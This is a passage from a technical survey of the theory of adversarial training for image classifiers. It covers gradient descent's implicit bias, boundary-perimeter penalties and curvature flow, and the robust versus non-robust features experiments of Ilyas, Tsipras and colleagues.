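Multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies the top and the bottom alike, so the estimate doesn't change. It still ignores curvature.

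Jakubovitz and Giryes also measured the overall size of the Jacobian (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) for networks trained on MNIST. In an undefended network, it averaged 0.140 at the original images and 0.188 at adversarially altered ones. Adversarial training left the average at the original images almost unchanged, at 0.141, but lowered the average at the altered images to 0.143. The slope now barely grew on the way to the boundary, as would be expected if curvature had fallen. This result comes from one small network on an easy dataset. On CIFAR-10, Roth and colleagues found that adversarial training also lowered the largest stretching factors at the original images, so the balance between reducing slope and reducing curvature seems to vary.

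### What gradient descent adds to the objective

The classifier that training produces depends on the optimiser as well as the penalty. On separable data, the logistic loss can approach zero along many directions of the weights, and gradient descent tends towards one of them. Researchers call this tendency its implicit bias.

For a linear classifier without an offset $b$ and an $\ell_\infty$ attacker, the favoured direction is the robust max-margin direction that Feng and Paudice studied. Since the attack lowers every margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, it solves

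$$\max_{\|w\|_2=1}\Big[\min_i\, y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)-\varepsilon\|w\|_1\Big]$$

The $\ell_1$ penalty comes from the attacker and the $\ell_2$ constraint from gradient descent. In their example with the points $(0.5,\,0.25)$ and $(0.5,\,0.5)$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$, the direction $(2,1)$ has an ordinary margin of 0.56, larger than the 0.50 for $(1,0)$. Subtracting the penalty reverses the order, leaving 0.22 for $(2,1)$ and 0.25 for $(1,0)$. The slope penalty therefore still determines the direction of the weights when the loss has almost vanished.

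This also explains why the $\ell_2$ attacks of Salehi and Hassibi left the direction of $w$ unchanged when all radii were equal. An $\ell_2$ attack subtracts $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$ from the margin, and this amount depends only on the length of $w$.

Gradient descent may take a very long time to reduce the penalty. For any chosen number of steps, Feng and Paudice constructed a dataset that keeps the loss high for that long. Each dataset is a single point with one coordinate equal to 2 and a huge number of others smaller than $\varepsilon$, for which the best weight is zero. But the penalty on a weight has a kink at zero, and its gradient is as large close to zero as far from it, so with a constant step size the small weights keep overshooting and never settle. Each overshoot is tiny, but the $\ell_1$ norm adds them all up. After 1,000 large steps of size $\eta$ with $\varepsilon=0.25$, the useful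 coordinate contributes at most $4{,}000\eta$ to the worst-case margin, and the others subtract at least $125{,}000\eta$. This requires about 16 trillion coordinates, so the construction shows what the theory cannot rule out but is little evidence about images.

Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, followed the penalty through the whole of training in a regression problem, where a linear model predicts a number. An $\ell_2$ attacker can enlarge a prediction error $e$ to $|e|+\varepsilon\|w\|$, so the worst squared loss is

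$$\tfrac12\big(|e|+\varepsilon\|w\|\big)^2=\tfrac12e^2+\varepsilon\|w\|\,|e|+\tfrac12\varepsilon^2\|w\|^2$$

The last term is a ridge penalty, the standard penalty on squared weights. The middle term makes the total penalty depend on the current errors. For normally distributed inputs with very many coordinates, Sabelli showed that training behaves much like ordinary least squares with a ridge penalty, except that the step size and the strength of the penalty change as training goes on:

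$$\eta_{\text{eff}}=\eta\,(1+a\varepsilon q),\qquad \lambda_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\varepsilon^2+a\varepsilon/q}{1+a\varepsilon q}$$

Here $q$ is the length of the weight vector divided by the typical size of the error, and $a=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$. For $\varepsilon=0.5$, the formulas give:

| Weights relative to errors, $q$ | Effective step size | Effective ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $1.04\,\eta$ | 4.08 |
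| 1 | $1.40\,\eta$ | 0.46 |
| 10 | $4.99\,\eta$ | 0.06 |

The attack acts mainly as a strong penalty while errors are large compared with the weights. Once the errors are small, it mostly makes the model fit the data faster.

If $q$ converges, the final weights are those of ridge regression with the final value of the penalty $\lambda_{\text{eff}}$. In a direction where the inputs have variance $v$, the model keeps a fraction $v/(v+\lambda_{\text{eff}})$ of the true weight. With a penalty of 0.46, it keeps 90% where the variance is 4 and 18% where it is 0.1, so it largely ignores directions in which the inputs hardly vary.

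Each training step in this analysis uses a fresh example, so the model has no fixed training set to memorise. The result describes the function that the min-max objective favours with unlimited data, and it may not hold for a large network trained on 50,000 images.

### How far the penalty reaches

The derivation applies at the training images. The stored-label classifier of Li and Li has no slope or curvature inside the training balls, so its penalty is zero, but it remains as steep as before around every other image. Explaining resistance on new images through smoothing therefore requires the further assumption that a network that is flat around many training images will also be flat around new images of the same kind.

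An experiment by Roth and colleagues partly supports this premise. They added noise to an input and counted how many ReLU units stayed in the same state, which indicates how large the linear region around the input is. Adversarial training considerably enlarged the regions around test images, which the network had not seen in training, but had no effect around random points of the input space, which look like static.

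Li and Li, however, found that as training continued, the steepest slope rose around test images but fell around training images. The two findings are compatible because Roth and colleagues compared an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one, whereas Li and Li followed one network over time. An adversarially trained network can lose some of its smoothness around test images late in training, when robust overfitting sets in, and still be smoother there than an ordinary network.

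The derivation also assumes that the inner attack finds the worst point. Suppose the loss at an image has a slope of 0.1 in the first coordinate and none in the second, but a curvature of 200 in the second, and the $\ell_\infty$ radius is 0.1. FGSM moves only the first coordinate and raises the loss by 0.01. Moving both coordinates by the full 0.1 reaches the worst point and raises the loss by $0.01+\tfrac12\times200\times0.1^2=1.01$. PGD would also miss this point if it started exactly at the image, but it finds the point from a random start, because the loss then has a slope in the second coordinate that leads outwards.

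A network trained on the one-step attack is penalised only for the 0.01, so nothing in its objective discourages the curvature. Tramèr and colleagues found this sharp curvature in the network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on one-step attacks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalised curvature directly, which recovered most of the robustness of PGD training.

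## The view that training shortens the decision boundary

Slope and curvature penalties only approximate the worst loss in a ball, and the approximation gets worse as the radius grows. Another version of the smoothing view concerns the decision boundary and starts from an identity that holds at any radius. In *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2022) proved that with two classes, the error under attack equals the ordinary error plus a penalty on the boundary's length, measured in a particular way.

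### The errors that an attacker adds

A classifier with two labels, 1 and 0, is just a region $A$ of the input space. It answers 1 inside $A$ and 0 in the rest of the space, written $A^c$. The theory allows regions of practically any shape and counts mistakes directly instead of using cross-entropy. Write $p_1(S)$ for the share of all data that lies in a region $S$ and has label 1, and $p_0(S)$ for the share that lies there and has label 0. The ordinary error is then

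$$R_0(A)=p_0(A)+p_1(A^c)$$

Now let an attacker move each input by any distance less than $\varepsilon$. The attacker can get an input with label 0 misclassified if it lies in $A$ already or is closer than $\varepsilon$ to $A$. The same holds for inputs with label 1 and the region $A^c$. With $\text{dist}(x,A)$ for the distance from $x$ to the nearest point of $A$, the error under attack is

$$R_\varepsilon(A)=p_0\{x:\text{dist}(x,A)<\varepsilon\}+p_1\{x:\text{dist}(x,A^c)<\varepsilon\}$$

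The set of points closer than $\varepsilon$ to $A$ consists of $A$ itself and a strip around it. If we separate the strips from the regions, the regions give the ordinary error, and the strips give the errors that the attacker adds:

$$R_\varepsilon(A)=R_0(A)+\underbrace{p_0\{x\in A^c:\text{dist}(x,A)<\varepsilon\}+p_1\{x\in A:\text{dist}(x,A^c)<\varepsilon\}}_{\varepsilon\,\text{Per}_\varepsilon(A)}$$

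The penalty is the share of data that the classifier gets right but that lies within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary. Bungert and colleagues divide it by $\varepsilon$ and call the result, $\text{Per}_\varepsilon(A)$, a perimeter, because a strip of width $\varepsilon$ along a boundary has an area of about $\varepsilon$ times the boundary's length. The perimeter is weighted because it measures data rather than area, and nonlocal because it depends on data up to $\varepsilon$ away from the boundary. A classifier that gets every input wrong has a perimeter of zero, because it has no correct answers for an attacker to change.

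The identity holds for any way of measuring distance, whether the data is a finite training set or the whole population. It also covers training on a mix of clean and attacked inputs, which Goodfellow and colleagues used. The average of $R_0$ and $R_\varepsilon$ is $R_0+\tfrac12\varepsilon\,\text{Per}_\varepsilon$, so an equal mixture halves the penalty.

### When a wavy boundary is worth its cost

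Suppose the data are spread evenly over a unit square and the attacker can move each point a straight-line distance of up to $\varepsilon=0.02$. A straight boundary across the square has length 1, and the strip within 0.02 of it on both sides has area 0.04. If the classifier gets nearly everything in the strip right, the penalty is about 0.04. For a wavy boundary of length 1.5, it is about 0.06. The waves are therefore worth having only if they reduce the ordinary error by more than 0.02.

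Whether they do depends on their size. Suppose the true labels switch exactly along a zigzag of length 1.5. One classifier follows the zigzag, and another uses the straight line through its middle.

| True boundary | Classifier's boundary | Ordinary error | Penalty | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 large waves, reaching 0.14 from the middle | Zigzag | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2 large waves | Straight | 0.070 | 0.021 | 0.091 |
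| 10 small waves, reaching 0.028 from the middle | Zigzag | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 small waves | Straight | 0.014 | 0.027 | 0.041 |

Without an attacker, the zigzag is better in both cases. Under attack it is still better for the large waves, but the straight line is better for the small ones. (The straight line's penalty is below 0.04 because it already misclassifies part of its own strip.)

Penalties are smaller when the two labels mix near the boundary. If the density of each class changes continuously, the best ordinary boundary runs where both labels are equally likely, so the classifier gets only about half of the nearby inputs right. The penalties for lengths 1 and 1.5 are then about 0.02 and 0.03, so waves need to reduce the ordinary error by only 0.01.

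The penalty on a boundary also depends on the attacker's norm. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can change both coordinates by 0.02 at once, so it can move an input up to 0.028 towards a diagonal boundary but only 0.02 towards a horizontal one. Adversarial training therefore penalises a diagonal boundary about 1.4 times as much as a horizontal one of the same length. With 3,072 coordinates, this factor can reach about 55, the square root of 3,072.

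The identity limits the shape of a good robust region at any radius. If $A$ has a spike narrower than $2\varepsilon$, every point in the spike is within $\varepsilon$ of a point outside $A$. Answering 1 there therefore makes no input with label 1 robust, and it leaves nearby inputs with label 0 open to attack. Removing all points of $A$ that lie in no ball of radius $\varepsilon$ contained in $A$ never raises the error under attack. Filling narrow notches never raises it either.

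### What happens as the radius shrinks

Ordinary training can leave the boundary partly undetermined, because where both labels are equally likely, the classifier can give either one without changing its ordinary error. Bungert and colleagues describe this as a possible source of vulnerability. Training against an attacker with a very small radius adds a penalty that is too small to change the ordinary error much but large enough to break these ties.

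Bungert and Stinson (2024), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, proved that as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, the best robust classifiers approach the one with the smallest perimeter among all classifiers with the lowest ordinary error. (Strictly, every sequence of solutions contains a subsequence that converges to such a classifier.) When the class densities are continuous, the perimeter in the limit is

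$$\text{Per}(A)=\int_{\partial A} p(x)\,dS$$

where $\partial A$ is the boundary and $p(x)$ is the density of data at $x$, with both labels together. If labels are a coin toss throughout some part of the input space, the boundary can cross it anywhere with the same ordinary error. Each unit of length costs half as much where the density is 0.5 as where it is 1, so the best crossing is short and avoids dense regions.

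The theorem needs four conditions:

- The data lie in a bounded region whose own edge is not too irregular.
- The density of each class is bounded, and the total amount by which it varies is finite, though it may jump.
- The combined density stays above some positive level everywhere in the region.
- A best ordinary classifier with minimal perimeter is regular enough. A sufficiently smooth boundary and continuous densities guarantee this.

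The unit square with abruptly switching labels shows why the last condition matters. If the true boundary is a straight line and the classifier's line lies 0.02 to one side of it, the classifier mislabels half the strip around its own line. The penalty falls from 0.04 to 0.02, but the ordinary error rises from 0 to 0.02, so the error under attack stays the same. A classifier can reduce its perimeter penalty just by making mistakes, and the condition ensures that the limit does not rely on such reductions.

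### How the best boundary moves as the radius grows

García Trillos and Murray (2020), in *Adversarial Classification*, had earlier studied how the best boundary moves as $\varepsilon$ increases from zero. Suppose inputs are single numbers, and the classifier answers 1 to the left of a threshold $b$ and 0 to the right. With $p_1(x)$ and $p_0(x)$ for the densities of the two labels at $x$, the best threshold satisfies

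$$p_1(b-\varepsilon)=p_0(b+\varepsilon)$$

Moving $b$ slightly to the right protects inputs with label 1 near $b-\varepsilon$ and exposes inputs with label 0 near $b+\varepsilon$. At the best threshold, these effects cancel.

For instance, let $p_1(x)=0.5-3x$ and $p_0(x)=0.5+x$ near zero. The ordinary threshold is $b=0$, where the two densities are equal. The condition gives $b=\varepsilon/2$, so for $\varepsilon=0.02$ the threshold moves to 0.01. This raises the ordinary error by 0.0002 and lowers the penalty by 0.0004. The threshold moves right because the combined density, $1-2x$, is lower there.

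With more than one input coordinate, the shape of the boundary matters too. To first order in $\varepsilon$, each point of the boundary moves into $A$ by the distance

$$\varepsilon\;\frac{p\,\kappa+\partial_n p}{\partial_n(p_0-p_1)}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the curvature of the boundary (not of the loss), which in two dimensions is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that fits the bend. It is positive where $A$ bulges outwards. The operator $\partial_n$ is the rate of change in the direction pointing straight out of $A$. The term $p\kappa$ flattens bends, and $\partial_n p$ moves the boundary towards regions with less data. The denominator measures how sharply the labels change at the boundary, so the boundary hardly moves where they change sharply.

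If the data have density 1 everywhere and the denominator is 10, an attacker with $\varepsilon=0.01$ moves a bend of radius 0.5 by about 0.002 and a bend five times sharper, with radius 0.1, by about 0.01. García Trillos and Murray proved that the one-dimensional equation gives the best classifier for small $\varepsilon$, under mild conditions. In higher dimensions, their proof assumes that the full equation of motion has smooth solutions.

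### Mean curvature flow

In mean curvature flow, every point on a boundary moves towards the inside of its bend at a speed equal to the curvature there. Straight parts stay where they are, and sharper bends straighten faster.

To connect adversarial training with this flow over longer periods, Bungert, Laux and Stinson (2024), in *A mean curvature flow arising in adversarial training*, changed the training problem. Their scheme starts from a best ordinary classifier $A_0$ and runs in rounds. In each round it replaces the current region $A_k$ by the region $A$ that minimises

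$$\frac1\varepsilon\int_{D}\text{dist}(x,\partial A_k)\,p(x)\,dx+\text{Per}_\varepsilon(A)$$

where $D$ is the set of inputs on which $A$ and $A_k$ disagree. Changing the answer for an input therefore costs more the farther the input lies from the old boundary.

This produces curvature flow because each round balances disagreement against perimeter. Where the data have density 1, moving a short piece of boundary inwards by a small distance $h$ adds $h^2/(2\varepsilon)$ to the disagreement term per unit of length and reduces the perimeter by about $\kappa h$. The sum of the two terms is smallest at $h=\varepsilon\kappa$, so if each round counts as a time $\varepsilon$, the boundary moves at speed $\kappa$. Without the distance factor, the move would add $h/\varepsilon$ to the disagreement term, more than the reduction in perimeter whenever $\varepsilon<1/\kappa$, and a smooth boundary would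 never move.

When the data are uneven, the speed into $A$ is

$$V=\kappa+\partial_n\ln p$$

which adds a drift towards thinner data. With evenly spread data in two dimensions, a circular island of radius $R_0$ shrinks so that after time $t$ its radius is $\sqrt{R_0^2-2t}$. At $\varepsilon=0.001$, an island of radius 0.1 would vanish after about 5 rounds and one of radius 0.5 after about 125.

Bungert and colleagues proved that the scheme converges to this flow as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. The data must lie in a bounded convex region, with smooth class densities and a combined density bounded above and below by positive constants. The starting boundary must be smooth and lie strictly inside the region. The result holds until the boundary first becomes singular, for example when an island vanishes or a narrow neck pinches off.

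The paper suggests that adversarial training may work because it locally minimises the length of the decision boundary. However, each round of its scheme takes labels from the previous classifier and measures distances to that classifier's boundary, whereas the ordinary training loop keeps the original labels. "Time" in the flow is also unrelated to the number of parameter updates in a network. Calculating the distances for images would take a lot of computation, so the paper proposes estimating them with attacks that look for the smallest successful alteration.

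### How far the robust boundary can lie from the ideal one

Shortening the boundary can move it away from the place with the lowest ordinary error. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, proved a limit on this movement. Let $A_0$ be the ideal region, with the lowest ordinary error, and $A_\varepsilon$ a region with the lowest error under attack. Inside any bounded part of the input space, the greatest distance from a point of either region to the other region is at most

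$$C\sqrt{\varepsilon}\ \text{ if the ideal boundary may have corners,}\qquad C\varepsilon\ \text{ if it is smooth}$$

The constant $C$ depends on the data, the norm and the number of input coordinates, but not on $\varepsilon$. "Smooth" has a special meaning for norms such as $\ell_\infty$, where it allows some boundaries with corners.

Even the weaker bound assumes that the ideal boundary has no cusps or other features sharper than corners, and that data have positive density everywhere. The densities must also be continuous and change at a limited rate near the boundary. The difference between the two class densities must grow at least in proportion to the distance from the ideal boundary, which excludes wide regions where the two classes are equally likely.

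The proof works by cutting a ball out of the robust region where it extends a distance $D$ beyond the ideal one. The classifier then gives the more likely answer inside the ball, a gain proportional to $D$ per unit of volume. The cut also makes inputs around the ball vulnerable to perturbation, a loss of about $\varepsilon/D$ per unit of volume when the ball's radius is proportional to $D$. If $D$ is much larger than $\sqrt\varepsilon$, the gain exceeds the loss, so the original region cannot have been optimal. When the ideal boundary is smooth, the ball can have a fixed radius, so the loss is only proportional to $\varepsilon$, and so is the largest possible $D$.

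A right-angled corner in the decision boundary illustrates the square-root scaling. Rounding off a length $r$ of the corner shortens the boundary, which reduces the loss by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon r$. It also misclassifies an area proportional to $r^2$, where the class densities differ by an amount proportional to $r$, and this adds about $r^3$ to the loss. The two effects balance when $r$ is proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so making the attack radius $\varepsilon$ 100 times smaller makes the rounded length 10 times smaller.

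An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was of order $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$ for $d$ input coordinates. For $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, that expression is 0.997, while the $\sqrt\varepsilon$ in the new bound is 0.01. The $C$ in the new bound typically grows only polynomially with $d$.

Morris and colleagues think this supports Preetum Nakkiran's argument that robust training loses accuracy when the available classifiers are too simple. If the classifiers are flexible enough, a robust boundary can stay near the ideal one. The constant is unknown for images, so we cannot use the theorem to determine how much of real networks' accuracy loss is avoidable.

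They also extend the bound to finite samples, but the number of examples required grows exponentially with the number of coordinates, $d$. For a boundary with corners, it is of order $\varepsilon^{-3d/2}$, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor, so ten coordinates at $\varepsilon=0.1$ require about $10^{15}$ examples. In this version the classifier labels only the sampled points, so the attacker can in effect move an input only to another sampled point, whereas an attacker on images can move it to any point in the ball.

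### Finding the best boundary

Searching over regions is hard because a point is either in or out. Bungert and colleagues (2022) replace the region with a soft classifier $u$, which gives each input a number between 0 and 1. Each threshold $t$ defines a region where $u$ is at least $t$, and the average perimeter of these regions over all thresholds is the total variation of $u$. The penalty is $\varepsilon$ times this total variation. This problem is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum, and some thresholds of an optimal soft classifier give optimal regions.

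The penalty still depends on the highest or lowest value of $u$ in each ball, so it has the same kinks at ties as the worst-case loss. *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* derives what can replace the gradient at those kinks.

The highest value of $u$ in a ball is also the highest average of $u$ that any probability distribution over the ball can achieve. Suppose a ball contains three points where $u$ is 0.2, 0.7 and 0.7. The highest value is 0.7, and we get the same average by putting all the probability on either of the last two points or splitting it between them in any proportion. Once we fix a distribution for every ball, the penalty is linear in $u$ and its slope is easy to compute. When several distributions tie for the highest average, each gives a valid subgradient, which is a substitute for the gradient where the penalty has a kink.

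Image-denoising methods use similar formulas for the ordinary total variation, and the paper suggests adapting these methods to adversarial training. However, the problem is convex in the classifier's outputs, not in a network's parameters, so these methods alone would not remove the difficulty of training a network.

### What this says about trained networks

The identity holds for any two-class classifier. If training lowers the error under attack by more than it lowers the ordinary error, the amount of correctly classified data within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary must have fallen. The boundary need not be shorter, since it may have moved to a place with less data.

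Adversarial training doesn't penalize parts of the decision boundary that lie more than $\varepsilon$ from the data. If two classes are 0.1 apart and $\varepsilon=0.02$, a boundary that stays inside the middle 0.06 of the gap has no penalty, whether it is straight or heavily folded. When classes are well separated, the penalty may therefore not favor a shorter boundary. The theorems on small radii exclude this case by requiring data everywhere in the region, and the bound for finite samples also requires both labels to occur everywhere. Natural images probably satisfy neither condition, since most points of the input space look like static.

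On a finite training set, almost all of the input space is empty in this sense, so the penalty on Li and Li's stored-label classifier is zero, however long its boundary is. Trimming thin parts doesn't remove the classifier's islands either, since each is a full ball of radius $\varepsilon$. The geometric theory alone therefore cannot refute the memorisation view.

The limit theorems also do not specify how small $\varepsilon$ must be, so we cannot use them to decide whether 8/255 is small enough for CIFAR-10. With more than two classes, several boundaries can meet at a junction. Morris and colleagues only hope that their estimate for boundaries with corners will help there.

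The theory has begun to cover models with parameters, which include neural networks. Morris and colleagues report that Lunk and colleagues showed in 2026 that adversarial training of such models still selects classifiers with small perimeters as the radius shrinks. This result concerns the best solutions and does not show that stochastic gradient descent, which updates the parameters using one small batch of data at a time, reaches them.

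## The view that training changes which features the network uses

Slope, curvature and boundary length describe the shape of a learned function, but not which patterns in an image it responds to. On the changed-features view, adversarial training makes a network rely on sturdier patterns instead of fragile ones. If the fragile patterns do predict the label, an ordinary network is vulnerable because it has learned something true about the images, and more data of the same kind would not remove the vulnerability.

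### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With labels $y=\pm1$ and positive numbers $\rho$ and $\gamma$, a feature is

$$\rho\text{-useful if } \mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho,\qquad \gamma\text{-robustly useful if } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma$$

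A useful non-robust feature agrees with the label on average, but an attacker can make the average agreement negative.

For example, suppose an input has two coordinates. The first has mean $+1$ or $-1$, depending on the label, and a standard deviation of 1. The second has mean $\pm0.1$, also depending on the label, and a standard deviation of 0.1. Each coordinate alone predicts the label correctly 84% of the time, and after scaling both have a usefulness of 0.71. An attacker who can move each coordinate by 0.2 lowers the first coordinate's usefulness to 0.57 and the second's to −0.71, so the second now predicts the wrong class 84% of the time.

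The definition of a useful non-robust feature is very broad. A network's own score is a function from images to numbers, so if a two-class network is accurate but easy to attack, its score may qualify. Ilyas and colleagues also accept Gabriel Goh's point that a feature could qualify by combining a robust, useful pattern with a fragile one that predicts nothing. The definition alone therefore can't show that images contain fragile patterns that predict the label, so that claim depends on experiments.

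### Why the worst-case loss removes weak features

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a distribution for which we can calculate what adversarial training does to such features. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

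where $\mathcal{N}(\eta y,1)$ is the normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. Take $p=0.95$, $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.04$. The strong feature $x_1$ is right 95% of the time. A single weak feature is right only 51.6% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has mean $0.04y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is almost always right.

An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with $\varepsilon=0.08$ can shift every weak feature by 0.08 towards the wrong class. Their average becomes $-0.04y$, so its sign is almost always wrong. The attacker can reduce the strong feature only from 1 to 0.92.

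The worst-case margin of a linear classifier is $y\,(w\cdot x)-\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. On average, a weak feature with a positive weight $w_i$ adds $w_i\eta$ to the ordinary margin but changes the worst-case margin by $w_i(\eta-\varepsilon)=-0.04\,w_i$. The table gives the results for a classifier with a weight of 1 on the strong feature. The margins are averages over inputs whose strong feature agrees with the label.

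| Weight on each weak feature | Margin, no attack | Margin, attacked | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | −3.08 | 99.99% | 0.1% |
| 0.005 | 3 | −1.08 | 99.9% | 1.5% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.92 | 95% | 95% |

Very small weights on the weak features, such as 0.001, would leave both accuracies at about 95%, but when $\varepsilon\ge\eta$ the worst-case loss is still lowest with zero weight on every weak feature. Tsipras and colleagues use the hinge loss with a penalty on squared weights. A positive weight on a weak feature lowers the average worst-case margin and adds noise to it, and both raise the expected hinge loss because that loss is convex. It also increases the weight penalty. A negative weight increases the penalty too, and it lowers the margin even without an attack.

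No classifier can achieve this robustness on this distribution without losing clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if $\varepsilon\ge2\eta$, a classifier with clean accuracy $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most $\delta p/(1-p)$. With $p=0.95$, a clean accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%. The attack makes an input whose strong feature is right look like a clean input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier that labels the clean input correctly must therefore mislabel the attacked one, and with $p=0.95$ these attacked inputs are 19 times as common as the clean inputs they resemble.

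The calculation uses the whole distribution, so overfitting does not affect it. Tsipras and colleagues found a partly similar result in real networks. Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy on the full datasets, although it could improve accuracy when the training set was small, especially on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 92.2% after ordinary training and 79.6% after adversarial training at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255.

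They also trained linear classifiers to distinguish the digits 5 and 7. Ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation and reduced the sum of the absolute weights from 41.1 to 13.7. Ordinary training on only a few of the most strongly correlated pixels produced a more robust classifier than adversarial training did, so for this task choosing the features was enough to make the classifier robust.

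Researchers dispute whether the toy distribution resembles natural images. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that its attacker does not produce proper adversarial examples. If the strong feature already indicates the wrong class and the attacker reverses the weak ones too, nothing in the input supports the original label. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that standard image datasets are separated well enough for a classifier to be both accurate and robust, so the trade-off is not intrinsic to them. The feature view can hold even if the trade-off is avoidable. Ilyas and colleagues give a distribution on which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training fails to find it because it still uses a non-robust feature.

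### Robustness without attacks in training

Ilyas and colleagues then tested whether changing only the training images could make a network robust. They first trained a network on CIFAR-10 against $\ell_2$ attacks of radius 0.5. For each training image $x$, they picked another training image at random and altered it by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activity as $x$ in the robust network's last hidden layer:

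$$\min_{x_r}\;\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2$$

Here $g$ maps an image to the activity of that layer, and $x_r$ is the image being altered. They gave the altered image the same label as $x$. What remains of the randomly chosen image is unrelated to this label, so mainly the robust network's features should help a new network predict it. They trained the new network without attacks and tested it on the original test images. As a control, they built a second dataset in the same way from an ordinary network's features.

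| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, $\ell_2$ radius 0.25 | Robust accuracy, $\ell_2$ radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images from robust features | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images from ordinary features | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Attacks with up to 2,500 steps, and others that used a different loss, lowered robust accuracy by no more than two percentage points, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the result. Networks with other architectures gave the same results when trained on the two datasets, which makes it unlikely that the images just encode the original network's weights.

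The new network was trained without attacks on its training images, so robust memorisation is a poor explanation for its resistance. But the result doesn't show that features matter more than smoothness, because the constructed images reproduce what a smooth network responds to, and a network that learns to respond to the same things may also become smoother. Much of the robustness was also lost. At radius 0.25, robust accuracy was 77.3% on the constructed training images, 62.5% on new, similarly constructed images and about 48% on ordinary test images. Part of the loss therefore comes from the difference between constructed and ordinary images.

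### What seemingly mislabelled images can teach

In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the fragile patterns predict labels by themselves. They altered each CIFAR-10 training image, within an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, until an ordinary network put it in a target class, and then relabelled the image as that class. Nearly every image in the new dataset looks mislabelled to a person.

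In one version, they chose the target class at random. In the other, each target was the next class in a fixed order, so every image labelled "cat" was a picture of a bird slightly altered towards "cat". They trained new networks on these datasets and tested them on unaltered images with their true labels. They used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a selection of ImageNet photographs grouped into nine broad classes.

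| Training set | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The result for the next-class version is more surprising, because a network that learned only the visible patterns would call birds cats and get almost all real test images wrong. The 43.7% accuracy must come largely from the tiny alterations, which were the only link in the training set between the images and the classes they were labelled with.

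When Ilyas and colleagues instead used an adversarially trained network to make the alterations, the new network's test accuracy in the next-class version was only 5.8%. Its accuracy was 65.5% when the test images were relabelled with the next class, so it had learned to match the visible patterns to the wrong labels. Small alterations made against the robust network therefore carried little predictive information, as we would expect if that network no longer relied on fragile patterns.

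The random-target version is weaker evidence. Alterations made with the robust network still gave 25.2% accuracy, well above guessing, and Goh showed that a network can get a little accuracy in this version from traces of robust features. Those traces can't easily explain the next-class result, because the robust features in that version indicate the wrong label.

Shared fragile features would also explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the next-class images. The better a design learned from these images, the more often adversarial examples from the original network fooled it. But Preetum Nakkiran constructed alterations that fool one network without transferring to others, and a new network trained on the altered images did not learn to classify ordinary images well. Ilyas and colleagues accept that vulnerability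 can have causes other than fragile features.

### Feature purification

The experiments of Ilyas and colleagues suggest that adversarial training keeps robust features and drops non-robust ones. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) propose in *Feature Purification* that it instead removes a small harmful part from each feature the network learned in ordinary training, without adding new robust features or discarding whole non-robust ones.

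They proved this for a two-layer ReLU network on artificial data of the form

$$x=Mz+\xi,\qquad y=\operatorname{sign}(w^*\cdot z)$$

The $d$ columns of $M$ are basic patterns at right angles to each other, $z$ gives the strength of each pattern in the input, and $\xi$ is noise. Only about $k$ of the strengths are non-zero, where $k$ is less than roughly $\sqrt d$. The strengths are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, and all patterns matter about equally for the label.

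Suppose $d=10{,}000$ and $k=64$, each pattern that is present has a strength of $\pm0.125$, and the entries of $w^*$ are $\pm1$, so the inputs have a length of about 1. Gradient descent tends to add to every neuron a little of the direction that best matches the labels on average. This direction is a mixture of all 10,000 patterns, which Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture. An ordinary input typically has a component of only 0.01 along it, and at most 0.08, so the mixture hardly affects how the network classifies ordinary inputs. But an attacker who moves an input by 0.1 along this direction changes the component by more than the 0.08 maximum, and this affects all the neurons at once.

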